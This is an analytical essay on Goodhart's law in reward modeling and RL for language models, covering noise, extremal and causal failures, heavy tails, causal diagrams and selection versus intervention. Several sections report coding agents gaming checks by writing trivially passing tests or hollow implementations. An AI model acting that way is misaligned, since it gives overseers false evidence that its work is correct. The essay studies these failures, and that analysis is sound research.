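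The training data could look identical in both versions. The versions differ in the assumed effect of making an ordinary answer a little longer without adding information. In the extremal version, this would improve the answer as long as its length stayed within the usual range, whereas in the causal version it would not help at any length. One could test which assumption holds by padding answers of moderate length and scoring them again, but Gao and colleagues offer the two versions only as illustrations.

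They add that causal Goodhart would behave much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. Suppose an answer's length is I + W, where I is its informativeness and W is an independent amount of padding. If quality depends only on I, padding acts as the noise Z. Choosing longer answers then improves quality, but by less than the extra length would imply. A model that learns to add only padding leaves quality unchanged.

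However, this assumes that padding is harmless. Gao and colleagues mention that in related experiments, optimized models produced very long answers when a short one would have been better. Suppose each unit of padding lowers quality by one unit. A model in training might first become more informative, then start padding when that gets harder. Its quality would rise, then fall because of padding, which never improved answers at any length. So for reinforcement learning, a falling gold score does not show that the failure was extremal. Gao and colleagues' reading of β depends on the further assumption that raising a mere correlate does no harm in itself. The label matters in practice because, by their calculation, fresh training data would help with the part of the failure in β but not with the regressional part in α.

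### Noise with heavy tails

The noise formula covers noise that is normal or tightly bounded. For other noise, whether the result holds depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly large values become rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* analyzes this using a proxy U = V + X, where V is the goal and X is an independent error.

Normal tails thin out very fast. Of the cases at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 percent are at least five above it. A very high value of the goal V or the error X alone is so rare that a high sum usually contains a moderately high value of each, so selecting for the sum keeps improving the goal. A heavy tail thins out more slowly than any exponential curve, so an even larger value is not much less likely than a very large one. A high sum then usually comes from one very large value. If the error has the heavier tail, that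 value is nearly always the error, and the goal is about as good as in a case picked at random. The expected value of the goal therefore rises under mild selection, then falls back to its starting level as selection gets stronger.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both results. If the error is independent and heavy-tailed, and the tail of the goal V is sufficiently lighter, the average of V among cases with U ≥ t approaches its average over all cases as t grows. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, this average grows without limit. The paper also shows that a KL penalty does not rule out the heavy-tailed failure.

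Noise alone can therefore make the goal fall, but if the noise is independent of the goal, the goal can't end up below its starting level. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that a return to the starting point shouldn't be called "catastrophic". The reply was that the name alludes to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses one skill while learning another, and that a worse outcome would require some dependence between error and goal. Gao and colleagues' fitted curves do imply a worse outcome, since both fall below zero and keep falling if optimization continues far enough.

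Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked approximately normal for the chat model's texts, and so did the smaller model's scores for random strings, but the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with exceptionally high rewards, and found none that would let a policy gain much reward with only a small KL divergence. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

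### Errors that depend on the goal

If the errors of reward models are light-tailed and independent of the goal, Gao and colleagues should not have seen a fall. Kwa and colleagues say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, but they think it more likely that the errors were not independent of the goal. Answers with large errors would then tend to be bad.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a mild-looking dependence between the error and V changes the outcome. Let V be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. The proxy is right on average at every value of V and exactly right for the best and worst cases. Yet V averages about 0.74 among cases where the proxy is at least 1, and only about 0.32 where it is at least 4. A true value of 4 or more occurs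 about 3 times in 100,000, while nearly 2 percent of all cases have a mediocre V and an error large enough to bring the proxy to 4. Kwa and colleagues say the average approaches 0 as the threshold rises. With the distributions they state, it approaches 1, but their point stands because the average still levels off. If the error were always normal with variance 4 and independent of V, the average would rise without limit.

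Right and wrong answers can differ in the same way. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano and Ishibashi (2026) analyze best-of-n by comparing the highest-scoring correct answers with the highest-scoring incorrect ones. They show that the top incorrect answers can outscore the top correct ones even when incorrect answers score lower on average, provided that their scores vary enough. Suppose a model produces correct and incorrect answers equally often. Correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. If both distributions are normal, about 63 percent of the answers that score above 0.5 are correct. Above 2 only half are, and above 5 only about one in 200. The proxy does not behave any differently at high scores in this example.

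Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence altogether. If goal and error are jointly normal, the expected goal still rises or falls in a straight line with the proxy. The slope is

(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(V + X).

This slope is positive whenever the goal varies more than the error. It is negative only if the proxy and goal are negatively correlated, and nobody would knowingly choose such a proxy. Jointly normal errors therefore cannot explain a curve that rises and then falls under selection, whether or not the errors depend on the goal.

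Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases shrinks toward zero even while the goal keeps improving, which they call benign Goodhart. The disappearance of that correlation therefore does not mean that further optimization does harm.

In their other case, the goal is never below zero, the error is heavy-tailed, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. As the proxy threshold m rises, the expected goal shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter if b = 3 and about an eighth if b = 4. The expected goal approaches zero, its lowest possible value, which independent noise could never cause. Because a lighter tail makes the expected goal fall faster here, light tails are reassuring only when the error has little to do with the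 goal.

A proxy's inaccuracy also does not determine what happens when the proxy is optimized. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so best-of-n does no harm. Khalaf and colleagues prove that under best-of-n, the true reward changes direction at most once as n increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

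Which of these happens depends on a single curve, as *Whether or Where?* (2026) makes explicit. Rank all the answers a model might give by proxy score, let u be an answer's position between 0 and 1, and let Q(u) be the average true reward at that position. The chance that all n answers fall below u is uⁿ, so the winner's position has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the expected true reward is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · nuⁿ⁻¹ du.

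The formula uses nothing else about the proxy. Khalaf and colleagues' deliberately broken proxy and the merely noisy one in Yano and Ishibashi's example both have a Q that declines toward the top, so both produce a fall. A best-of-n curve like those of Gao and colleagues therefore shows that the highest-scoring answers are worse than some lower-scoring ones, but it doesn't show whether noise or an unfamiliar region is the cause. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the decline of the gold reward to overestimation by the proxy, which is true whether the overestimation comes from noise or from an unfamiliar region.

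Kwa and colleagues call for more research on why answers with large errors should have low value. They suggest that such answers may trigger features in the proxy that are undesirable by the true standard. If so, it might be possible to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people prefer, so that a high score from a large error would at least do no harm.

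## The view that it depends on how the feature is related to the goal

On a third view, "wrong feature" covers more than one kind of failure, and we have to know how the feature is connected to the goal before we can say whether rewarding it will fail causally, extremally or through noise. For example, an employer who wants a happy workforce could reward managers for raising pay, and a water company that wants clean water could reward engineers for passing a contamination test. Neither reward scores the goal itself, but more money does make people happier, at least up to a point, while passing a test doesn't make the water cleaner.

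### Parents, children and siblings of the goal

Mateusz wrote up the typology of structure, function and randomness from a colleague's ideas. It builds on an earlier set of causal diagrams that label each proxy by its family relation to the goal, with arrows running from parents to children.

Money is a direct cause of happiness. Somebody who pursues money to be happy will get happier for a while, but eventually more money will hardly help. If they keep pursuing it, they give up free time and good relationships, which are also direct causes of happiness.

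The result of a water test is a causal effect of water quality. The test checks a sample for a few common contaminants, so clean water passes, but so does water that contains only other contaminants. If the people being inspected choose which contaminants to test for, they can choose ones that were unlikely to be in the water.

A job test score is a sibling of job performance, because skill causes both. The test stops working once the questions leak, because seeing them in advance can also produce a high score.

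The number of pirates is disconnected from the climate. Pirates became rarer over the last 200 years as the world warmed, but recruiting more of them would not cool it. Anyone who searches enough variables will find correlations like this. A government that listed everything correlated with economic growth might build amusement parks because they were on the list.

These diagrams do not include constituents, because a part does not cause the whole. The table below adds them. Its last column assumes that somebody sets the feature directly and changes nothing else.

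| Relation of feature to goal | Example | Goal under selection | Goal under intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constituent | Apples, when the goal is the amount of fruit in a basket | Usually rises, but can fall if baskets with many apples hold little else | Rises by exactly the amount added |
| Cause | Money, for happiness | Rises, then levels off | Rises, then levels off |
| Effect | A good water test, for clean water | Rises, with some loss to noise | No change |
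| Shared-cause correlate | A job test score, for job performance | Rises, with some loss to noise | No change |
| Unrelated feature | Pirates, for the climate | No change, outside the data that suggested the link | No change |

A constituent can look worse in observed data than it turns out to be when somebody acts on it, whereas a correlate looks better. Suppose the goal is to have more fruit in a basket and, across many baskets, each extra apple goes with 1.5 fewer pieces of other fruit. Baskets with more apples then hold less fruit overall, so anyone going by the data would conclude that apples are bad for the total. Yet putting one more apple in a basket adds one piece of fruit.

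In the row for causes, the two columns agree as long as nothing else links the feature to the goal. They also agree about the failure. If happiness stops rising above some income, choosing richer people and making people richer are equally useless beyond that point. By Garrabrant's test, the failure is therefore extremal rather than causal, even though money is a cause of happiness. Following his advice to check that the proxy causes the goal would not have revealed the problem.

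The rows for effects and shared-cause correlates have the same entries, and people easily confuse the two. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes asking a programming agent to add unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, in the hope of getting correct code. The agent can write tests that pass without the careful work that normally accompanies them. In the paper's account, that work produces both the tests and the correct code, so the tests are a shared-cause correlate of correctness, although the paper calls them "a symptom of good code, not a cause of it".

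The difference between an effect and a sibling matters when somebody improves the goal without changing the shared cause. Anything that makes water cleaner also tends to improve its test results, so a reward for an effect at least rewards real progress. A reward for a sibling rewards progress only when it comes through the shared cause. For example, a worker with better tools will do the job better but score no higher on the hiring test.

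Picking out the years with the most pirates would pick out cooler years, because pirate numbers and temperatures both have a trend over time, but next year's pirate count does not help predict next year's weather.

Medical researchers use similar diagrams to decide when a drug trial can measure a surrogate, such as tumor growth, instead of waiting to see how long patients live. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* includes the treatment in the diagram as a separate element. The treatment may prolong life entirely through the surrogate, partly through it and partly directly, or independently of it. So knowing exactly how the surrogate relates to survival is not enough to predict what a particular drug will do. Rewards have the same limitation, because the right-hand column of the table describes only one kind of action and does not cover an agent that raises its test score by acquiring skill. *How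 Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide, and adds that not every proxy becomes harmful.

### Being wrong about the causes while only selecting

A designer can get the causal diagram completely wrong without encountering causal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three such mistakes under the heading "Non-Causal Goodhart Effects in Causal Systems". In all three, a regulator uses a wrong diagram to select among existing cases and does not change anything.

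One mistake is to ignore a shared cause. A manager believes that whatever the job test measures leads directly to good work, but skill causes both the test score and the good work. Suppose the score and the performance each equal skill plus independent, normally distributed noise. If skill has a variance of 4 among the applicants and the noise in the score has a variance of 1, each extra point on the test predicts 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 extra points of performance, so the manager still hires well by choosing high scorers, despite being wrong about the cause.

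Test scores predict performance less well if the applicants become more alike in skill, even if nobody tampers with the scores. Suppose the applicants now all come from one demanding course, and the variance of their skill is only 0.25. An extra point on the test then predicts 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2 extra points of performance, and it would predict none if they were all equally skilled. Manheim and Garrabrant say that selection with the shared cause fixed resembles extremal Goodhart, because the cases now come from a different regime.

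A regulator can also mistakenly ignore an intermediary, a variable between the goal and the metric that adds its own noise. If the goal has a variance of 4 and the regulator assumes noise with a variance of 1, they will again expect 0.8. A second link with equally large noise lowers the actual figure to 4/6, or about 0.67. This is still regressional Goodhart, but the effect is larger than the regulator expected.

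The regulator may also overlook a cause of the metric or of the goal. If this cause varies in the same way as the noise the regulator allowed for, it adds to the regressional loss. If its distribution has a different shape, or its effect is not linear, the result is extremal Goodhart.

Manheim argued in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that when mistakes about causal structure lead to regressional or extremal failures, those failures are no more worrying than others of the same kinds, because optimizing less hard and letting people correct the metric as they go are remedies for both. He used "causal Goodhart" only for actions that themselves change how things are connected. In reply to a reader, he agreed that this excludes cases where people misjudge the causes and so tell an AI to optimize something they later regret. In his example, someone asks an AI for a cup of H₂O. The AI knows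 that water has a normal and a heavy form and serves equal amounts of each, and the harm takes months to show.

This answer would remove many wrong-feature rewards from the causal category, but it is hard to reconcile with his paper with Garrabrant. That paper treats the failure as non-causal only if the regulator does nothing but select. It classifies the failure as a form of causal Goodhart if an agent responds to an incentive by finding a new way to raise the metric. The designer's mistake may be the same in both cases. For example, a manager who relies on a test whose questions can leak will lose little until applicants can buy the questions, when the losses will become large.

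### What each failure predicts as the proxy rises

To be useful to someone watching a training run, the categories should predict different things. We can start the proxy U and the goal V at zero and consider each mechanism alone.

For noise, let U be V plus independent noise, where V and the noise are both normal with the same variance. By Gao and colleagues' formula, selecting for one more point of U then brings half a point of V. For a purely causal failure, let U = S + A, where S is skill, A is whatever the agent adds to the score by other means, and V depends only on S. If the agent raises only A, V does not change. For an extremal failure, let V = U − U²/8. V rises almost one for one with U while U is small, so someone who had seen only values of U up to 1 would have little reason to worry, but V peaks at U = 4 and then falls.

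| Proxy | Goal, noise only | Goal, causal only | Goal, extremal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between noise and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Ordinary data are enough to estimate how noisy a proxy is and to discount its scores accordingly. An extremal failure is harder to anticipate because those data may not show the downturn at extreme proxy values.

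Plotting the goal against the proxy isn't enough to identify the category of failure. A curve that rises and then falls can come from an extremal failure, or from a causal failure in which raising the feature uses up something the goal needs.

An applicant has ten free hours before the job test. An hour of practice adds one point to both skill and score. An hour spent memorizing leaked questions adds two points to the score and nothing to skill. At first the applicant doesn't know about the leak and fills all ten hours with practice, which brings both skill and score to 10. Then the applicant finds the leaked questions and replaces practice with memorizing, hour by hour. Each hour switched raises the score by one point and lowers skill by one point, until the score is 20 and skill is back at zero.

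Plotted against the score, skill rises and then falls, much as in the extremal column. But here an hour of practice adds the same amount of skill at every score, and memorizing lowers skill only by taking time from practice. The curve alone can't distinguish the two cases, but giving the applicant an eleventh hour that is good only for memorizing would. Skill would stay the same, whereas in the extremal case pushing the feature up still hurts even when it takes no effort away from anything else.

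*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) develops a general model of people in the applicant's position, who divide their effort among actions. Some of these actions are gaming and others are self-improvement, and the evaluator's rule determines which are rewarded. The paper shows when an evaluator can get people to put effort into improvement.

Neth discusses a model in which the fall is much more general. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and a limited budget restricts which combinations are possible. In his example the features are happiness x and beauty y, neither can be negative, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If the goal is x + y and an optimizer maximizes x alone, it ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. The goal drops from 6 to about 4.25 if both features started at 3, but rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, if both started at 2.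 Rewarding a constituent of the goal can therefore either lower or raise the goal's value.

Now suppose the goal is x alone and the reward is y alone, a wrong-feature reward. If both start at 3, the budget has enough slack for y to rise to about 3.58 while x stays at 3. After that, y can rise only if x falls, and x is zero when y reaches its maximum. This follows from a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which Neth reproduces. If the proxy increases with every feature it scores, and increasing any feature always uses more of the budget, then maximizing the proxy drives every feature it omits to its lowest value, here including the goal. Neth suggests that this may explain why correlations disappear under optimization.

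The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that achieving more of the goal always takes more resources. But in Miller and colleagues' example, improving the goal could make the rewarded feature easier to raise. If practice made memorizing much faster, the applicant would keep some practice in the schedule. The theorem also describes only the end point, where the optimizer has raised the proxy as far as it will go. An agent whose training stops earlier may not have used up the slack.

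Noise can produce a fall too, as Kwa and colleagues proved for heavy-tailed errors. So a falling goal is compatible with all three mechanisms.

One can instead classify failures by their outcomes and leave the mechanism open. Majka and El-Mhamdi define four classes by what happens as the proxy approaches its maximum:

- No Goodhart: the goal approaches its maximum and the proxy stays correlated with it.
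- Benign: the goal still approaches its maximum, though the correlation fades to zero.
- Weak: the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the expected goal approaches its minimum.

The noise column above is benign, the causal column is weak and the extremal column is strong. But the applicant's skill also ends at its minimum, so this causal failure counts as strong too.

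The meanings of "strong" and "weak" have also changed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls Goodhart's law strong if the proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top proxy values. Independent noise meets that condition if its tail is heavier than the goal's. By the newer definition, this case is only weak, because the expected goal falls back to its starting level but no lower. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the older definition.

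A flat curve is also hard to interpret. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* gives two broad reasons why a surrogate may fail to predict survival: uncertain measurement, and a weak causal link between the surrogate and survival. In the BOLERO-2 trial, the breast cancer drug everolimus delayed disease progression by 6.5 months but did not measurably lengthen patients' lives. This looks like a purely causal failure, in which the drug affected the surrogate but not survival, but part of the improvement in the surrogate could have been measurement error. The paper raises the possibility that frailer patients left the count early more often in the everolimus group, perhaps because of side effects. The patients still counted in that group would then have been healthier from the start.

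### Attempts to rebuild the categories

The original four categories sometimes separate cases that look almost the same. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* classifies an agent that writes passing tests without real development work as causal Goodhart. It classifies an agent that writes trivially passing tests to maximize test coverage, the share of the code that tests run, as extremal Goodhart. Both agents produce tests that check very little. In 2,243 runs, agents satisfied a checking program with hollow implementations. The paper also classifies these runs as extremal, though one could equally say that the agents raised the score in a way that bypassed the goal.

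*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to the taxonomy's categories. Regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law originally described, and a definition broad enough to include it would include much else. The adversarial category is also too broad to be very useful. It describes agents, while the regressional and extremal categories describe statistical relationships, though this later bothered the author less.

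The mismatch suggests separating how the link breaks from the process that puts pressure on it. The process might be a person picking from a list, a training algorithm, or a rival with other plans. With any of these, the link could in principle break because of noise, because the process reaches an unfamiliar region, or because it bypasses the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant partly make this separation by defining, besides the ordinary cobra effect, a "non-causal cobra effect", in which an agent with an incentive only selects and so makes regressional or extremal failures worse.

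Mateusz starts again from the causal diagram. Someone acts on an intervention variable in order to change a target, and reads the target through a measure. They can be wrong about three aspects of this arrangement:

- Structure: which variables affect which. Researchers developed Alzheimer's drugs against amyloid plaques in the brain, but the plaques may be only a symptom of the disease.
- Function: the form of an effect. Doctors used to advise keeping small children away from allergens, which turned out to have the opposite of the intended effect, because the immune system needs exposure to learn which foods are safe.
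- Randomness: how the chance components vary. Planners who assume that very severe accidents are rarer than they are will prepare too little for the worst ones.

How the error arose is a separate question. The person may have learned the wrong diagram from the start, learned a correct one that later became outdated, or learned a correct one that their own action then made wrong. Mateusz notes that, strictly speaking, an action cannot change a complete causal diagram, so if it seems to, the diagram was missing a variable.

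In this scheme, causal Goodhart is an error of structure, extremal Goodhart is a special case of an error of function, and adversarial Goodhart is a change in the environment between learning and acting. Regressional Goodhart is harder to fit into the scheme. Mateusz assigns it to cases where the intervention affects the measure both directly and through the target, because the chance variables in these diagrams have no causes and so no action can raise them. But an action that raises the measure directly is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Mateusz would thus count a model that learns some facts and also deletes its hedges as a regressional failure, and a model that only deletes its hedges as a causal one.

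The scheme handles a cause whose effect levels off well, because "money makes people happier" has the right causal structure but the wrong function. It is less suited to cases where one party writes the reward and another acts on it. Mateusz attributes every Goodhart problem to a misunderstanding of the causal relationships, but the engineer who rewards speed and the trained agent may both understand them.

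In the 2025 workshop paper *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi argue that when a model learns from data, ignoring the causal structure can be enough to produce a proxy misaligned with the true goal. They distinguish three arrangements of the goal, the proxy, the variables the model learns from and any hidden variables. The first is the classic confounder, which corresponds to the shared-cause row of the table, the second is a new arrangement they call "mirror confounding", and the third is a cascading structure adapted from earlier work.

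## Whether training a model selects or intervenes

By Garrabrant's test, a causal failure disappears when someone only samples cases with a high proxy value. If training on a reward only selects high-scoring outputs from those a model already produces, the failure isn't causal, and rewarding the wrong features must fail through noise or at extreme values. The failure can be causal only if training sets those features in some way other than selection.

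*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example that seems to support the view that training selects a model. Someone who chooses an algorithm by its results on test inputs need not worry about causal Goodhart, because the choice doesn't affect how well the algorithm performs. One could describe training a neural network in the same way, since it ends with one setting of the parameters out of all the possible ones.

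But this description would make every kind of training a selection. Selection preserves a correlation only if the cases come from the population in which people observed it. A designer who rewards confidence has noticed that confident answers written by people or by one model tend to be correct. Nobody has observed that the most confident of all possible networks are also the most accurate, and there is little reason to expect it.

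### Selection and control

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski draws a related distinction in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process constructs a candidate, receives a score for it and tries again. Trying one candidate does not change how good the others are, and only the final output matters. A control process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path. It gets only partial feedback, and each action affects which options remain.

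Training involves both selection and control. When engineers train a network in a physics simulation to control a robot, the training is a search that produces a controller. Demski adds that reinforcement learning grew out of problems in which every action counts, although people now often use it as a search in which only the final agent matters. He suggests that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object.

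By these criteria, most training is selection, but that doesn't settle whether it also intervenes causally, because Demski's selection processes can construct their own candidates. A program that repeatedly edits an essay and keeps the most confident version is a selection process in his sense, but it intervenes on the wording as an editor who deletes hedges does. Selection in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense requires candidates that came about in the usual way. For a language model, the question is therefore whether training favors answers the model would sometimes have given anyway or changes how it produces answers.

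### The case that training only selects

Best-of-n selects from a fixed model's answers. It multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u of the proxy reward by nuⁿ⁻¹, so the multiplier depends only on the answer's reward and is at most n.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, but its ideal result has a similar form. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximizes

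E[f(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, f(y) is the reward for answer y, and β is the strength of the penalty (not the β in Gao and colleagues' curves). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy for a prompt x is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(f(y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof rewrites the objective as

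β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. At the maximum, each answer's probability is therefore its original probability multiplied by a weight that depends on its reward. If β is 0.5, one extra point of reward makes an answer e² (about 7.4) times as likely relative to the others.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the same interpretation. The simplest case is a filter that discards any answer containing a curse word and draws another. The clean answers all become more likely, but their relative probabilities stay the same.

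Best-of-n and penalized training usually produce somewhat different distributions. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for one-token outputs with continuous rewards, the two coincide exactly only if the reward's distance below its maximum follows an exponential distribution. For long outputs, the difference per token shrinks to zero under assumptions that include n growing exponentially with length. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with only three possible outputs in which best-of-n isn't close to the ideal policy until n is about 50. The argument that training selects doesn't need the two distributions to match, because it requires only that an output's weight depend solely on its reward.

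Suppose that f scores only how confident the wording is. For a given prompt x, let w be the factor by which training multiplies the probability of every answer with confidence c. Then

P(correct and f = c | x) after training = w · P(correct and f = c | x) before,

P(f = c | x) after training = w · P(f = c | x) before.

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels w, so P(correct | f = c, x) is the same before and after training. Training changes how often the model answers a given prompt confidently, but not how likely a confident answer to that prompt is to be correct.

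Suppose someone asks a model the same question 100 times. It gives 50 confident answers, of which 40 are correct, and 50 hedged answers, of which 20 are correct, so its accuracy is 60 percent. If training makes each confident answer four times as likely relative to the hedged ones, 80 percent of the answers will be confident and accuracy will rise to 72 percent. As the penalty gets weaker, accuracy approaches 80 percent.

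Rewarding a correlate works here because the model gives more of the answers it was already stating confidently, which were more often right, instead of deleting hedges. On another question, the confident answers might be wrong more often, and accuracy would fall, but samples from the original model would have shown this in advance.

### Easy and hard prompts

The derivation holds the prompt fixed, but designers often measure the link between confidence and correctness across many prompts. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. The model answers 90 percent of the easy ones correctly and sounds confident on 80 percent of them. On the hard ones, both figures are 20 percent. Suppose also that confidence and correctness are unrelated among answers to any one prompt.

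| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are confident | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Accuracy of confident answers | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| Accuracy of hedged answers | 90% | 20% | 34% |
| Accuracy of all answers | 90% | 20% | 55% |

The last column pools the answers to easy and hard prompts. Out of 100 answers to each kind of prompt, 80 answers to easy prompts and 20 to hard ones are confident, and 72 + 4 = 76 of these are correct. Of the 100 hedged answers, 18 + 16 = 34 are correct.

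When training makes every answer confident, the model still correctly answers 90 percent of the easy prompts and 20 percent of the hard ones, so its accuracy stays at 55 percent. A designer who sees only the last column might expect it to rise to 76 percent.

Difficulty is a shared cause of confidence and correctness, and the model can't choose its prompts. An editor who picks confident answers from the whole stack does get 76 percent, because most of them answer easy questions. A model in training has to answer the hard questions too. In Pearl's notation,

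P(correct | confident) = 0.76, but P(correct | do(confident)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

Choosing among outputs to the same prompt is therefore an intervention relative to the correlation pooled across prompts. This is consistent with the derivation, because the accuracy of confident answers to each prompt never changes.

Milder training does not improve accuracy either. If training makes confident answers four times as likely relative to hedged ones, the model will sound confident on about 94 percent of easy prompts and 50 percent of hard ones. Overall accuracy stays at 55 percent, but the accuracy of confident answers drops from 76 to about 66 percent, so readers who judge answers by their tone will make more mistakes.

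One might object that nobody has set anything in this example, because the model would sometimes have given each of these answers to that prompt anyway. Manheim and Garrabrant would have some reason to agree, since they treat selection with the shared cause held fixed as non-causal and compare it to extremal Goodhart. The result of Garrabrant's test depends on where the samples come from. The failure disappears if someone samples confident answers from all prompts together, but remains if they sample from one prompt at a time.

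I think the causal description is more useful here, because the extremal one implies that the fix is to optimize less, but no amount of optimization raises accuracy in this example.

 Measuring the correlation separately for each prompt would have revealed the problem.

Training a reward model on comparisons partly controls for confounders such as prompt difficulty. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, each comparison was between two answers to the same prompt, so differences in difficulty could not make confident answers look better. A designer who uses pooled statistics to write a reward for confidence by hand lacks this protection. Comparisons don't protect against raters who simply like a confident tone.

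### Where the derivation stops applying

The formula for π* describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Korbak and colleagues point out that this policy may lie outside the distributions a given network can represent. A network also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update made after one prompt changes its answers to others. Over thousands of prompts, the network may learn to leave out "perhaps" whatever the answer.

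In the example with 100 answers to one question, such a network would give the same answers as before in a firmer tone. Its accuracy would stay at 60 percent instead of approaching 80 percent, although either policy would earn the full reward for confidence. Leaving out the hedges is an intervention even within a single prompt.

The penalty favors the more accurate policy, but only slightly. A policy that gives only the answers that were already confident has a KL divergence of about 0.69 from the original policy. One that states all the old answers confidently has a divergence of about 0.80, if the relative frequencies of confident answers stay the same among the correct ones and among the incorrect ones. With no penalty, both policies score equally well on the training objective, as does one that gives only confident wrong answers. When many outputs share the highest reward, the reward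 does not determine how often the model should give each.

This matters in practice because most of the reinforcement learning runs in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used no such penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early. What the model learns then depends heavily on which changes the training procedure finds first. However, Gao and colleagues found that plots of gold score against proxy score look fairly similar for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which is some evidence that their training behaved like selection.

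The derivation also assumes that an answer's reward stays the same while the model changes. Training on self-certainty violates this assumption, because the score comes from the model's own next-token probabilities. Demski mentions objectives that depend on the search's own choices, but sets them aside as a complication.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the reweighting formula to an agent's trajectory, the full sequence of states it passes through. But an agent that acts in the world can achieve the reweighted distribution only if it controls everything the formula reweights. Ashton's dog lacks that control, because training can't make high air pressure more common, and the dog can get more high readings only by pressing the button. The weather plays the same role here as difficulty does in the example with two kinds of prompt.

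### A wrong feature that fails under selection

Even when training does nothing but reweight a fixed set of outputs, rewarding a wrong feature can do harm. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, models a reward that mixes the goal with a spurious feature:

f = αq + (1 − α)s.

Here q is the probability that an output is truly acceptable, s is a feature that people's preferences happened to reward, and α is the weight on true acceptability. Compared with a reward of αq alone, the spurious part multiplies the weight of outputs with acceptability q by

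m(q) = E[exp((1 − α)s/β) | q],

an average over the original model's outputs with that acceptability. If s is unrelated to q among the answers to a prompt, m(q) is the same for every q and cancels out. Training then raises acceptability just as it would with a reward of αq. The spurious feature pulls acceptability down when m(q) is larger for less acceptable outputs. As the penalty weakens, the largest values of s increasingly dominate the average, so a few rare outputs can matter a great deal.

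Gans illustrates this with three possible outputs and α = 0.6:

| Output | Original probability | True acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The original model's average acceptability is 0.743, and reward and acceptability are positively correlated across its outputs. But the third output has the highest reward, so as β approaches zero the model produces almost nothing else, and average acceptability falls to 0.4.

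As β decreases, acceptability rises and then falls. At β = 0.1 it is about 0.82, because training mainly shifts probability from the second output to the first. It peaks at about 0.86 when β is between 0.03 and 0.04, and drops below its original level only when β is less than about 0.008. Best-of-n produces the same pattern without training: average acceptability is about 0.84 for the best of 4 outputs and 0.47 for the best of 100.

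This failure isn't causal by Garrabrant's test. The third output was just as unacceptable before training, and anyone who sampled the original model's highest-scoring outputs would have found it. Although the reward scores a feature that is not part of the goal, the failure is closer to extremal Goodhart, because the feature's correlation with the goal holds among common outputs and reverses among the highest-scoring ones. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes a similar case in which the proxy U and the goal V are correlated, but every possible point lies within a circle around zero. Choosing the point with the highest U from a growing number of points tends to raise V at first, but eventually leads to the point on the edge of the circle where U is at its maximum and V is zero.

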